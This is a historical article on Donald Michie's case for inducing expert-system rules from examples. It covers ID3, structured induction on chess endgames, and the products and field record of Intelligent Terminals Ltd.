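# Donald Michie's inductive expert systems and Intelligent Terminals Ltd

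## Why Michie wanted expert systems to learn from examples

Donald Michie (1923–2007) was a British artificial intelligence researcher. He broke codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, later ran the Machine Intelligence Research Unit at the University of Edinburgh, and in 1983 helped found the Turing Institute, a research company in Glasgow. From the late 1970s he argued that interviewing experts to get their rules took too long, and that a computer should instead work out the rules from the experts' decisions on particular cases. This method is known as rule induction. His company, Intelligent Terminals Ltd, sold software based on it.

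*Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Michie, 1985), the printed version of a talk from April 1984, defines an expert system as a program that holds useful human knowledge, gives advice from it, and explains its decisions on demand. Michie considered the explanations essential. He wrote that a program that makes good decisions but cannot explain them in terms the expert recognises may be worth a lot of money, but belongs under another heading, such as operations research or automatic control.

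An expert system of this period has two main parts. The knowledge base holds rules of the form "if this situation, then this action", and the inference engine is the program that applies them. On each cycle it finds the rules whose "if" part matches the current facts, selects one, and carries out its action, which may be to draw a conclusion, give advice or ask a question. If the user asks why, the system displays the sequence of rules that led to the answer. By the early 1980s programmers knew how to write inference engines, and the harder task was filling the knowledge base.

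### Building a system by interview

*The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes the work of a knowledge engineer, who draws out rules from a specialist, codes them, runs them on cases, and comes back with the failures. The paper also recounts how Michie helped name the job. When the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum described one of his programs to him in 1968, Michie called it "epistemological engineering". Feigenbaum thought the phrase clever but unpronounceable, and shortened it to "knowledge engineering".

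His opening example was PUFF, a program that diagnoses lung disorders from breathing tests. The engineers went through 100 carefully chosen cases with a lung physiologist and derived 55 rules, which no medical textbook of the time contained. The gaps and inconsistencies that emerged sometimes surprised or frustrated the physiologist. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the human diagnosis roughly 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match counted as agreement. The work took less than 50 hours of the physiologist's time and less than ten man-weeks of engineering.

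PUFF was a success, and Feigenbaum presented it as a quick one, but its 55 rules took something under fifty working days, or only slightly more than one rule a day. Alen Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Michie's unit, considered one rule per man-day, debugged and installed, to be adequate progress. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, gave a slightly higher rate of "a few rules per man day" and added that a complex task might need hundreds or thousands of rules.

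That pace is tolerable for a system the size of PUFF but far too slow for a really large one. Shapiro observed that the largest rule bases in use had not grown much beyond 2,000 rules, and compared this with the computer scientist Jurg Nievergelt's estimate that a chess grandmaster remembers some 50,000 patterns. Shapiro admitted that a pattern is not always a rule, but at one a day, 50,000 rules would take a single engineer about two hundred years.

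Michie also complained that, nearly ten years after the first laboratory demonstrations, the expert systems earning money in the marketplace could "be counted on the fingers of two hands".

### The argument from apprenticeship

Feigenbaum had already called the acquisition of knowledge from specialists the bottleneck problem of applied artificial intelligence. No one involved disputed this, but he and Michie disagreed about whether patient work could solve it. Feigenbaum, citing PUFF as evidence, argued that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", but that a second person can uncover this private knowledge by painstaking analysis, provided the expert is working on a large number of specific problems at the time.

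Michie reported that the more complex a skill is, the smaller the share of it an expert can put into words. The rest is intuition, which even the expert cannot access. Interviewing experts would therefore fail just where customers would most want it to work. If the share stayed the same for every task, knowledge engineering would always be slow but possible, and the industry could live with that. He said his Edinburgh laboratory had run "quite extensive tests" on the question, that the results were conclusive, and that the inaccessible region begins surprisingly early as complexity increases.

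Michie's case for learning from examples depends heavily on this claim, but he gave little support for it. He did not name the tasks, say how many experts were involved, or give a measure of how much of a skill someone had managed to state. The laboratory that produced the tests also had the most to gain from the result. The claim is plausible, and Shapiro held much the same view, but he worked in the same unit.

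Shapiro did offer a reason to expect this. A chemical company hires a mass spectroscopist to interpret spectra, not to explain how it is done, and there is no reason to assume the spectroscopist can explain it well. Experts have also largely forgotten how they learned their trade.

Yet experts do pass on their skills, and Michie's argument builds on this. Employers usually hire an expert both to handle real cases and to train recruits. The expert trains them mostly by presenting a "cleverly graded and sequenced series of tutorial examples", from which the apprentice reconstructs the master's way of judging, rather than by reciting the rules of the craft. Experts can therefore pass on their skill without having to explain it. If a program could likewise turn a set of example decisions into explicit rules, engineers could get round the bottleneck. Michie called this route a "northwest passage".

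The analogy has a weakness, which Michie partly acknowledged when he said that the apprentice must be "in a suitably prepared state". He meant only that the apprentice can learn by example. But a human apprentice also arrives knowing a great deal about what matters and what can safely be ignored, which someone has to supply to a computer.

Michie still wanted to talk to experts, but he wanted them to convey their knowledge mainly through examples. In the procedure he described, the expert supplies examples, the machine displays the rules it has induced, and the expert decides whether they make sense and whether she can check them in her head. If she dislikes part of the result, she may edit a rule directly, though more often she supplies new examples aimed at that part. The process repeats when customers report errors. Michie required from the start that the expert be able to read the induced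 rules.

### How ID3 grows a decision tree

ID3, a program by the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan, made this practical. It developed from the Concept Learning System, which Earl Hunt and two colleagues published in 1966. Michie suspected that computer scientists had overlooked that system because Hunt was a psychologist and had published "in the wrong subculture". Quinlan knew of it because he had assisted Hunt as a doctoral student in Sydney.

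In 1978 Michie was teaching a graduate course at Stanford and set the class a problem he had brought from Edinburgh. Students had to write a program that could decide, from the features of a chess position with king and rook against king and knight, whether the knight's side was lost within a fixed number of moves. As far as the Edinburgh group could tell, the task was too complex for conventional programming. Quinlan, who was visiting Stanford, tried the exercise and had a working program by the end of term. In *Decision Tree Learning with Ross Quinlan* (2026), an episode of the podcast *Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here?*, he described how a course he took on sabbatical drove him to invent the algorithm.

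ID3 starts from a training set, a collection of cases whose correct classes are already known. Each case lists values for the same attributes, such as "weather" or "sheltered". ID3 then produces a decision tree, which begins with a test on one attribute and has a branch for each possible value, with further tests along the branches until each path ends in a decision.

Usually many different trees fit the same training set. Quinlan preferred simple ones, on the ground that a simpler tree is more likely to have caught some real structure in the problem and so to be right about new cases. Generating every possible tree and choosing the simplest would take far too long, so ID3 builds one tree from the top down and at each point tests the attribute that removes the most uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. For a set with *p* cases of one class and *n* of the other,

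I(p, n) = −[p/(p+n)] log₂ [p/(p+n)] − [n/(p+n)] log₂ [n/(p+n)]

This is zero when all the cases belong to one class and one bit when the classes are equal. Testing an attribute A splits the set into subsets, one for each value, with pᵢ and nᵢ cases in the i-th. The information gained is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy after it, with each subset weighted by its size:

gain(A) = I(p, n) − Σ [(pᵢ+nᵢ)/(p+n)] I(pᵢ, nᵢ)

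Shapiro illustrated the program with the question of whether to use an umbrella. The three attributes are the weather (wet, dry or blustery), whether you are sheltered, and whether you are already soaked. They give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Shapiro covered them in five lines of examples, because he had added a "don't care" mark to ID3 that lets one line stand for several cases. Only one combination calls for the umbrella, when the weather is wet and you are neither sheltered nor already soaked.

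With one "use" case and eleven "don't use" cases, the starting entropy is about 0.414 bits. Splitting on weather gives three groups of four cases. The dry and blustery groups are all "don't use", so their entropy is zero. The wet group has one "use" and three "don't use", an entropy of 0.811 bits. Since that group is a third of the cases, the average remaining entropy is 0.270 bits and the gain is 0.143. Splitting on shelter gives six sheltered cases, all "don't use", and six unsheltered cases, one "use" and five "don't use", with an entropy of 0.650 bits. Half of that remains, so the gain is only 0.089. The figures for "soaked" are the same. Weather therefore goes at the top of the tree, which fits common sense, since it settles eight of the twelve cases at once and either of the others settles six.

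Within the wet branch, four cases remain and the two remaining attributes tie, at 0.311 bits each. ID3 then takes whichever comes first in the file that describes the attributes, which here is "sheltered". The finished tree is:

```
weather
    blustery: don't use
    dry: don't use
    wet: sheltered
        yes: don't use
        no: soaked
            yes: don't use
            no: use
```

Because of the tie, part of the tree's shape depends on the order in which a person typed a list. Someone also chose the proportions of the examples. Counting each combination once treats wet, dry and blustery days as equally common, and a record of actual days in Edinburgh would give different gains and possibly a different tree. Quinlan distinguished training sets taken from historical records, which reflect real frequencies but may miss rare cases, from sets of tutorial examples that an expert has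 picked to cover the rare cases. The formula works on both kinds of set. He also conceded that choosing one test at a time cannot guarantee the best tree overall.

For large collections, ID3 repeats this procedure in a loop. It picks a random subset of the cases, called the window, and grows a tree that classifies all of them correctly. It then tests the tree on the remaining cases. If the tree misclassifies any, ID3 adds some of them to the window, discards the whole tree, and grows a new one. Michie remarked that people find this shocking because we hang on to our theories and patch them, but that starting again is less work for a computer. A very hard problem might take 19 or 20 rounds. Quinlan reported correct trees after only a few rounds on training sets of up to 30,000 cases with as many as 50 attributes.

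A tree learned from examples can't be guaranteed fully correct unless someone tests it on every possible case. Quinlan did derive limits on the expected error, and Michie pointed out that, oddly, under the theory's assumptions accuracy depends on the size of the training set and not on the total number of possible cases. If that holds in practice, a modest number of examples may be enough for a very large problem.

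### What people still have to supply

ID3 needs a source of correct answers, which Michie and Shapiro called an oracle. The oracle may be a human expert, the outside world or, for some chess endgames, a complete database of the true value of every position, which a computer has built by working backwards from finished games. Michie described a student project at the University of Illinois in which Helmut Braun induced rules for forecasting the Dow Jones index over the next fourteen days. Braun tried taking his answers from the archived predictions of a professional forecaster and from what the index actually did. One would expect the actual results to give better forecasts, since a system trained on an expert's decisions learns the expert's mistakes along with the skill.

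Human experts make mistakes, and wrongly classified examples were a major annoyance in Shapiro's own work. Some showed up as a "clash", in which two examples had identical attribute values but different answers. For instance, one long-legged, spotted, long-necked herbivore might be recorded as a giraffe and another not. But a clash can equally mean that the program needs more attributes to tell the animals apart. Shapiro also found that experts are poor at writing out a complete training set in advance. They do much better when they can see the current rule and look for a case that breaks it, which is closer to how a master corrects an apprentice.

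The attributes also have to come from people, and Michie knew of no source for them other than the specialist. He thought this was much less to ask of experts than whole rules, because experts who cannot say how they decide can easily list what they look at. If they list too much, the algorithm leaves the useless attributes out of the tree, but it cannot supply an attribute that nobody thought of. Choosing attributes was not always easy, however. When Michie praised ID3 for producing one of Quinlan's chess trees in 34 seconds of computing, he added that the program had relied on a good deal of human work in choosing the 49 attributes.

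## Chess endgame experiments with structured induction

Michie's group tested rule induction mainly on chess endgames, when few pieces are left. A computer can work out the true result of every position in a small endgame, so researchers can check a rule without relying on an expert's opinion. Shapiro compared chess with five other tasks, including analytical chemistry and IQ tests. Only chess was at once fully defined, hard for people, varied in the thinking it demands, well documented, and supplied with a numerical scale of skill. Experimenters can also make it easier by removing pieces.

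The program that builds a complete database works backwards and applies a different test to each side. With White to move, White wins if at least one move leads to a position already marked as a win. With Black to move, White wins only if every legal move leads to one, so the program counts down Black's untested moves and marks the position as a win when none is left. In king and pawn against king, the longest win takes 19 moves by each side. With about seven moves to consider at each turn, a forward search would have to cover about 7³⁸ positions, which is far too many to search.

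Databases can also contain mistakes. One of Shapiro's recorded a win for White in a position where capturing the black rook produces stalemate, a draw in which the side to move has no legal move. He found the error by comparing the database with a rule induced from experts' examples, which was unlikely to contain the same mistake because it came from a very different method.

### A correct tree that nobody could read

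The exercise Michie set at Stanford, on king and rook against king and knight, grew into a series of experiments by Quinlan. The 34-second tree that Michie praised had 49 attributes and came from 715 examples. It ran about five times faster than the best program Quinlan had written by hand.

Chess masters could make no sense of it. In *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, Gaines (1995) repeats Michie's description of their reaction as "just a total blackout", without even scattered glimmers of sense. By Michie's definition, such a program was not an expert system, however fast and accurate it was.

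Rules written without induction could also be unreadable. Shapiro mentions a program for king and pawn against king that Don Beal wrote in 1977 as a table of 48 rules. It was correct and very fast, but people who inspected it could not follow it.

### Splitting the problem

Shapiro wanted "brain-compatible" rules, meaning rules that a person could both understand and apply mentally to a case. He and his colleague Timothy Niblett developed structured induction, a method that borrows from ordinary programming practice. An expert splits the problem into subproblems from the top down, and the computer then induces a small rule for each from the bottom up.

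His harder test case shows how this works. White has a king and a pawn on the square a7, one step from the far edge of the board, where it can become a queen. Black has a king and a rook, and it is White's move. The question is whether White can force a win. Since White is about to gain a queen, the team reasoned that only a delay Black can exploit will prevent it. They split the question into five smaller ones:

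- Can White safely capture the rook?
- Does a black piece control the square where the pawn will promote?
- Is White in stalemate?
- Does Black threaten a delayed skewer? (In a skewer the rook attacks the king along a line and takes the new queen behind it when the king moves away. Here it needs a preparatory check.)
- Is there a simpler delay to promotion?

A programmer can code the first three directly as attributes, but the last two need further splitting. A simple delay, for instance, may come from a threat of checkmate, a white king that is in check or in the pawn's way, or a double attack. The team kept splitting until every attribute at the bottom level was easy to code, ideally in no more than a screenful. When one attribute grew to 55 lines, Shapiro turned it into a subproblem with five attributes, none longer than 21 lines.

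In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* (1995), Michie describes how the engineer interviews the expert. The engineer shows the expert a position, asks what he needs to know to judge it, and repeats this with further positions until the list of attributes stops growing. Induction then produces a rule that combines these attributes. Once the expert approves the rule, it gets a name and serves as a single attribute in the rule one level higher.

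Quinlan's ID3 required a complete file of classified cases, but none existed at first for the a7 endgame, so Shapiro wrote Interactive ID3. The expert types in a position, the program calculates its attribute values, and the expert supplies the answer. If the example contradicts the current rule, the program adds it to the training set. If the example agrees with the rule but has a new combination of attribute values, the program stores it and checks every later rule against it, and it ignores examples that add nothing.

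The remaining possibility is a clash, and the simpler endgame, king and pawn against king, gave an example that exposed a missing attribute. White may have two ways to win, by advancing the pawn to promotion or by bringing the king to a commanding square. In certain positions Black can stop either plan but has no move that stops both. Attributes that deal with each plan separately cannot show this, so the team added one called "interfere".

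Repairs were harder for pawns on the edge of the board. The team needed eight rounds to remove all the clashes, and the list of attributes grew from four to ten. Changing a definition to fix one clash often caused another.

### The two experiments

Shapiro's 1983 thesis reports an experiment on each endgame. King and pawn against king, with Black to move, has 83,622 legal positions. Niblett acted as the expert and chose the subproblems and attributes, while a complete database supplied the answers. The structured rule needed about 60 examples, while ID3 without the structure needed 304, using the same pool of attributes. Both kinds of rule classified every position correctly. The whole job took about six working weeks. Shapiro also generated 128 unstructured trees with different program settings. They took an average of 23.9 milliseconds to classify a position, against 19.1 for the structured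 rule, though the fastest tree took 13.9.

Because the database gave perfect answers, it exposed every failure, and it was tempting to patch an attribute to fix a single wrong position. Some attributes became cumbersome and hard to follow as a result. Shapiro found the rules for the a7 endgame easier to understand, and thought this was because the experts correcting the attributes there had to understand them.

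The a7 endgame has 209,718 legal positions, and Shapiro knew of no one who had written down a full set of rules for it. The team built its rule entirely from people's examples and saved versions of it at four stages. When a database became available, Shapiro could count exactly how many positions each version got wrong.

| Stage | New examples | Total examples | Positions wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
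| 1 | 101 | 101 | 1,918 |
| 2 | 80 | 181 | 227 |
| 3 | 80 | 261 | 69 |
| 4 | 103 | 364 | 15 |

Stage 1 took four working weeks and the other three took six more. Shapiro then corrected the last 15 errors in under two hours, using the database and a feature that generated explanations of the rule's steps. The total of 364 examples includes 39 duplicates, which is why the thesis elsewhere gives the figure as 325.

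This is the strongest result in the thesis, because the team built the rule without access to the database. It is weaker as evidence that induction can extract a master's hidden knowledge. Shapiro and two graduate students at the University of Illinois, all modest players by his own account, did the first stage. They worked out the endgame as they went along, and their rule was 99.1 per cent correct before any master saw it. Danny Kopec, a US National Master and former Scottish champion, then supplied the examples that exposed most of the remaining errors.

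The finished rule consisted of nine trees on four levels, with 108 nodes. The 50 unstructured trees that Shapiro generated averaged about 96 nodes, so the structured rule was slightly larger. Any gain in readability came from dividing it into named parts. It also used about 18 per cent more resources to run than the average unstructured tree, measured by memory multiplied by computing time. Shapiro thought this was a small drawback for a rule that people could understand.

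### How much the structure contributed

Shapiro found that 61 examples were enough to regenerate the finished a7 rule, compared with 175 for a correct unstructured tree. When he gave ID3 the same 61 examples without the structure, the 66 trees it produced were only 72.1 per cent correct on average. Always answering "won" would have been correct about 62 per cent of the time, because White wins that share of the positions.

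From this he estimated how much of the rule's power came from the structure. Someone who knows only the proportion of wins faces an uncertainty, in bits per position, of

H = −0.619 log₂ 0.619 − 0.381 log₂ 0.381 ≈ 0.959

A completely correct rule removes all of this uncertainty. For each faulty tree, Shapiro calculated how much uncertainty about the true result remained once the tree's answer was known, and subtracted that from 0.959 bits. On average the trees removed 0.151 bits. He credited the other 0.808 bits, 84 per cent of the total, to the structure.

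The figure is sensitive to the choice of tree and examples. The best of the 66 trees removed 0.410 bits, and the same calculation with that tree gives the structure a 57 per cent share. With the right 175 examples, ID3 removes all 0.959 bits without any structure, so the structure's share would be zero. Shapiro noted that the result might partly reflect a weakness of ID3, which had to handle all the attributes at once in the unstructured runs but only a few at a time in the structured ones. The structured runs also had extra help because their examples included answers to the intermediate questions, such as whether a delayed skewer was threatened.

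The unstructured runs were also not really independent. They used attributes that the team had developed while splitting up the problem, and Shapiro admitted that he would not have known how to attempt an unstructured solution without them. This suggests that the structure mattered more than the comparison shows, since it helped people find the attributes. However, 61 and 175 are both the sizes of trimmed sets that could only be identified afterwards. People had supplied 364 examples to build the rule.

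The experiments support only the narrower claim that, given good attributes, dividing the problem sensibly lets ID3 learn a correct rule from far fewer examples. They provide little evidence about work outside chess, because every position has one correct answer, nothing relevant is hidden, and the list of possible cases is complete. Shapiro ended by asking how well the method would work where an expert's judgements are speculative or impossible to verify, as they often are in medicine or business.

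The experiments also involved very few experts, and nobody spent the same ten weeks trying to write the a7 rule by interviewing experts. The claim that interviews could not produce it rested on the opinion of the chess masters Shapiro consulted. Two other Illinois students did a follow-up with the pawn on b7 and reached 94.8 per cent accuracy. Shapiro called their experience "fully confirmatory", but their error rate was more than five times that of his own first stage.

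### A similar answer without the subproblems

Gaines, a computer scientist at the University of Calgary, returned to the a7 endgame in 1995. He suspected that the trees were unreadable because the tree format often has to repeat the same tests on several branches. His program, Induct, instead produces a graph of general rules with exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions. He first tried it on an easy version of Quinlan's rook and knight problem, with 647 cases. The resulting rule treats the knight's side as safe by default, which is correct for 613 cases, and one sentence can describe the conditions that pick out the other 34.

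For the a7 endgame, Gaines gave Induct all 3,196 combinations of attribute values that occur in legal positions, with their correct results but without Shapiro's subproblems. Induct produced a compact graph whose upper part closely resembled the one he obtained from the experts' structure. The two graphs differed mainly in a small group of rare exceptions. He concluded that the experts' knowledge lay mainly in the attributes they had chosen, and less in how they had divided the problem.

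That is a serious challenge to the 84 per cent estimate. However, Induct had the complete set of cases, and its attributes came from the structured work, so the result does not show that the structure was useless, or how many examples Induct would need if people had to supply them. Gaines himself judged his graph understandable, and left it to chess experts to examine the exceptions. Michie responded cautiously, also in 1995. He mentioned Gaines's claim as a possible alternative to structured induction and said that assessment of the method was at an early stage.

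### Getting the computer to split the problem

Structured induction still required a person to invent the subproblems, which is impossible if nobody understands the subject well enough. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, a report to the US Army, describe an attempt to find human concepts for the endgame of queen against two bishops. They sent thirteen chess masters and analysts a winning line of 71 moves and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and one suspected that there might be no organised pattern to find.

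Stephen Muggleton, a colleague of Michie's, wrote two programs to take over this work. Duce starts with a large set of detailed rules and tries to shorten them. If several rules contain the same group of conditions, it can replace the group with a new term and ask the user to name it. In one example with toy blocks, two rules both require block B to be on A and C to be on B, and the user names the shared condition "stack". At each step Duce looks for the change that saves the most symbols. Muggleton applied it to Shapiro's a7 data and quickly got a correct, structured solution. Gaines reported that it had 13 subproblems and 553 rules, which made it at least ten times the size of his own solution.

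Cigol, the successor to Duce, could also invent relations between objects. Michie and Hayes-Michie tested it on a much simpler question, whether a position with king and rook against king is legal. They gave it only the squares the pieces stood on. After two examples with the kings next to each other, Cigol generated a rule that was far too general, and the user rejected it. Cigol then generated a new relation linking 4 with 5 and 5 with 6, which the user named "adjacent".

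When the researchers let the program accept all its own suggestions, it usually adopted some false ones, so a person still had to recognise which were worth keeping. The researchers nevertheless described Muggleton's programs as the first fully successful algorithms for automatic structuring, although performance tests on the legality problem were still under way.

Michie later reported a different approach to the same problem, in which he and Michael Bain gave a tree-learning program the six coordinates of the three pieces. With 700 training examples, the program did no better than the 67 per cent it could have scored by always answering "legal". When they added the 15 differences between pairs of coordinates as new attributes, accuracy rose to about 98 per cent, but the trees had 40 to 50 nodes and were hard to read. Cigol's rules for the same problem were short and clear but incomplete,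 and the best of five sets scored 91 per cent.

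## Intelligent Terminals Ltd, its products and the evidence from practice

While his group worked on chess, Michie was selling rule induction to businesses through Intelligent Terminals Ltd. This commercial work could test the method on the less certain problems that Shapiro had left open.

### The company

Michie was a director of Intelligent Terminals Ltd. The company's founding date is unclear, but it had a product by 1982. *Some comments on rule induction* (Bratko and Michie, 1987) cites a user manual that the company published in 1982. Niblett and Shapiro, who developed structured induction at Edinburgh, wrote the manual with one other person. The company supplied computers for Shapiro's thesis work, and Muggleton thanked it for facilities in his own Edinburgh thesis, *Inductive Acquisition of Expert Knowledge* (1986). Leaflets from about 1985, held in the Turing Archive in Cambridge,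 describe the company as an "Industrial Associate of the Turing Institute".

The company shared people and equipment with the university unit and the Turing Institute, and people who had helped to make its products wrote many of the early reports on them.

Intelligent Terminals was still publishing manuals in 1986. The Turing Institute, a separate organisation, ran into financial trouble from 1989 and closed in 1994. It is unclear what happened to Intelligent Terminals, how much it sold, or whether it ever made a profit, so commercial success cannot be used as evidence for the method.

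### From ACLS to RuleMaster

The company's first product was ACLS, the Analogue Concept Learning System. It extended ID3 to numerical attributes with a method devised by Andrew Blake of Edinburgh University. ACLS can set a threshold for a number such as a temperature and send the cases on either side down different branches.

Intelligent Terminals supplied ACLS to Export Software International, which packaged it for business users as Expert-Ease. The package ran on the ACT Sirius and the IBM PC. According to the April notice *Expert ease* (1984), it let even "the most inexperienced of computer users" build an expert system within hours. It apparently cost £1,500 plus VAT.

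Bloomfield, in *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, estimated that Expert-Ease could hold roughly 250 to 300 examples, with up to 31 attributes, so Quinlan's chess problem would not have fitted. Bloomfield also found that one extra example could sometimes change the induced rule substantially and bring in attributes the old rule had not tested. The distributors warned customers not to use the program where chance plays a large part. Michie listed several early uses of the approach, including interpreting error messages in the programming language Pascal and classifying lymphatic cancers, but gave no results for them.

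ExTran, a package based on the programming language Fortran, could explain its advice as it ran. Bratko and Michie presented this ability as an advance on Expert-Ease, and Michie's definition of an expert system required it.

Intelligent Terminals and the Radian Corporation of Austin, Texas, sold RuleMaster, a commercial version of software that Muggleton wrote for his thesis. It combined a variant of ID3 with a language for the induced rules and a facility for explaining decisions. Users could arrange the rules in a hierarchy, as in structured induction. They could also write some rules by hand and connect the system to outside data sources.

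Muggleton reported that a prototype took about six person-months to build with this software, while designers who relied on interviews reported two to three man-years for systems of similar size. That makes induction four to six times as fast, although elsewhere in the thesis he put the saving at ten times or more. He compared his own projects with published reports on other people's, so differences in the tasks and teams could explain some of the gap. He also conceded that the knowledge bottleneck had "merely shifted", because someone still had to divide the problem into parts.

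### The soybean comparison

Michie's best-known evidence that induction could beat interviewing experts came from a system for diagnosing soybean diseases. Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky of the University of Illinois built it in the mid-1970s with Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist. They used Michalski's own induction program, not ID3 or any product of Michie's company. Michie considered it an open question whether Michalski's algorithms could become cost-effective tools.

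Michie based his account of the comparison on *An Application of Variable-Valued Logic to Inductive Learning* (Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen, 1976). The training set had 307 cases, each with 35 attributes, and covered 19 diseases. On 376 new cases, the rules the engineers had obtained by interviewing Jacobsen were 83 per cent accurate. The induced rules were more than 99 per cent accurate, with one plant misclassified. Jacobsen then worked hard to improve his own rules and raised their accuracy to 93 per cent. By Michie's account, he eventually abandoned them and adopted the machine's rules as his reference material.

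Michalski and Chilausky (1999), in *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples*, a reprint of a paper from 1980, also compared the two methods, but the numbers of cases differ from Michie's. *Large Soybean Database* (1988), a data set taken from the 1980 work, came with 290 training cases and 340 test cases in later use. Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, published in 1983, also give results for 340 cases, probably the same ones:

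| | Expert's rules | Induced rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those suggested | 96.9% | 100% |
| Average number of diseases suggested | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The induced rules again did better, but the second row shows that the expert's rules nearly always included the right disease. They often failed to put it first, so much of their error was in the ranking.

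The ranking depended on a scoring formula as well as on the expert's knowledge. Each of the expert's rules had significant conditions and merely confirming ones, and the researchers assumed that these should count for 80 and 20 per cent of the score. For powdery mildew, the significant conditions were late summer, abnormal leaves and mildew on the upper leaf surface. The confirming ones were low rainfall and at least normal temperature. A plant that met all three significant conditions and one of the two confirming ones scored

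0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

The same plant scored 0.79 for downy mildew, close enough for the system to list that disease as an alternative. Different weights could change the order of such a list even if the expert's knowledge stayed the same.

The expert's rules may also have been written down incorrectly. Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, passed on notes by Marion Edwards, who had tried to rerun the 1980 analysis. The expert's rule for one root rot required below-normal rainfall, yet all ten cases in the public data had above-normal rainfall. For a leaf spot, the expert's rule and the induced rule had contradictory rainfall conditions. Edwards could not reproduce the published results even for simple rules, though she suspected, correctly, that the public data differed from the original. If the rule the researchers tested contained the faulty rainfall condition, the error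 would have unfairly lowered the expert's score.

A gap of 16 to 26 percentage points is still large. Two sets of results show that a program can find better diagnostic rules than one team obtained by interview, but not how a more skilful team, or one with a better scoring formula, would have done.

### Systems in industry

In 1996 the World Congress on Expert Systems gave Michie its Feigenbaum Medal for turning machine learning into an "industrial-strength tool", according to AIAI's *Donald Michie Home Page*. Two of the systems that earned him this reputation used RuleMaster.

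EARL diagnoses faults in large oil-cooled transformers, which cost between $150,000 and $1.5 million to repair or replace. As a transformer deteriorates, gases dissolve in its cooling fluid, and a specialist can infer the fault from their relative amounts. Charles Riese, a software engineer at the Hartford Steam Boiler insurance company, built the system with help from Muggleton. Michie reported that it agreed with its expert in all 30 test cases. In *Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction*, Langley and Simon (1995) report a larger test in which EARL disagreed with the expert in only 4 of 859 cases, and add that the system was in regular use in 1990. These results are strong evidence that EARL reproduced its expert's diagnoses well. They don't show how often the expert was right about the transformers, and nobody built a rival system by interviewing the expert, so induction can't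 be compared with that method here.

WILLARD forecasts severe thunderstorms in the central United States. Its builder, the meteorologist Steve Zubrick, induced rules for 30 modules from about 140 examples, out of some nine million possible situations. That is fewer than five examples per module on average, so each example contributed almost as much as a handwritten rule, and a good deal of the knowledge must have gone into choosing the modules.

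Michie wrote that WILLARD, a system for forecasting severe storms, compared favourably with the professionals at the national storm forecasting centre "over a number of test cases". Langley and Simon describe a one-week test, with five severe storms, in which WILLARD's predictions were more accurate than those of traditional methods. Muggleton, who had worked on the system, claimed only that its forecasts usefully complemented the official ones. In 1995 Langley and Simon did not count WILLARD among systems in regular use.

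British Petroleum had a much larger system. Bratko and Michie cited a 1986 conference paper by Slocombe, Moore and Zelouf of BP as an example of industrial success. They were probably referring to a program that designs vessels for separating natural gas from crude oil. According to Langley and Simon, the developers used structured induction and 1,600 examples to produce some 2,500 rules in 25 sets. By 1987 four sites were using the program, which did in ten minutes what had taken experts more than a day. This speed is little evidence of the quality of the designs. The rules also outnumber the examples, which is odd because a tree normally has no more occupied branches than examples. Either people wrote some of the rules directly or the two figures count different things.

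Langley and Simon, who came from outside Michie's circle, collected many other cases. These are relevant to whether induction worked in practice, though it is mostly unclear which of them used Intelligent Terminals' software.

| Task and user | Who reported it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of nuclear fuel pellets, Westinghouse | The developer | Earlier statistical methods, which had only partial success |
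| Borderline credit applicants, American Express UK | Michie | Loan officers at most 50% accurate, induced tree 70% |
| Circuit-board faults, a European electronics laboratory | Michie | None given |
| Scheduling materials, a South Korean steel company | Michie | Human experts, with comparable results |
| Pump faults, the Italian chemical firm Enichem | The developers | Rules built by interview, which were less accurate |
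| Care of rolling emulsions, a Slovenian steelworks | The developers | A failed attempt to elicit the rules by interview |

The Enichem and steelworks cases are most relevant to Michie's argument, because in both someone had tried interviewing first. At Enichem, the researchers had built a working system by interview, then replaced its rules with new ones induced from 209 pump measurements that the expert had labelled. But they had also asked the expert about causes and used the answers to guide the induction, so this was partly a success for interviewing.

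The American Express project took less than a week. Michie and his colleagues used 1,014 past cases to produce a tree of about 20 nodes. The company put it straight into use and liked being able to tell applicants the reasons for a decision. The 70 per cent figure is impressive if the comparison was fair, but a lender cannot know whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Michie and his colleagues also built the tree from business records, so his argument from apprenticeship had little to do with it.

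All of these cases are limited as evidence because Langley and Simon set out to review successes, and their list cannot show how many customers tried induction and gave up.

### The dispute over Expert-Ease

Brian Bloomfield of the Open University published his critique of Expert-Ease in 1987. Michie and Bratko, a computer scientist in Ljubljana, replied in the same journal, and Bloomfield answered them in *More comments on rule induction*. Michie declared his interest as a director of the company that developed and supplied the product.

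Bloomfield asked why experts who cannot explain how they decide should be any better at choosing a set of examples that captures their skill. Listing some past decisions is easy, but covering a whole subject is much harder. Bratko and Michie answered that experts' ability to choose such examples was "a regular empirical finding". They cited the soybean study, in which they said the program had learned from an "expert-supplied training set".

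Michie's own earlier account undermines this answer. He had described the training set as 307 cases with "confirmed diagnoses", and Michalski and colleagues described their examples as diagnoses made by plant pathologists. Experts had classified the plants, but neither account mentions them choosing cases to teach the program something. The study is therefore weak evidence on the disputed point. Shapiro's a7 endgame, where people did choose the examples, would have been a much better reply.

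Bloomfield's own counterexample was John Roycroft, a chess endgame specialist who spent 18 months at the Turing Institute and told him that supplying examples was "traumatic". Yet Muggleton reported that Roycroft found it natural to teach a program by example and readily recognised the strategy it induced. The two reports may concern different tasks. Muggleton had asked for sequences of moves, which is how chess players normally describe a plan, while Roycroft may have been complaining about classifying isolated positions.

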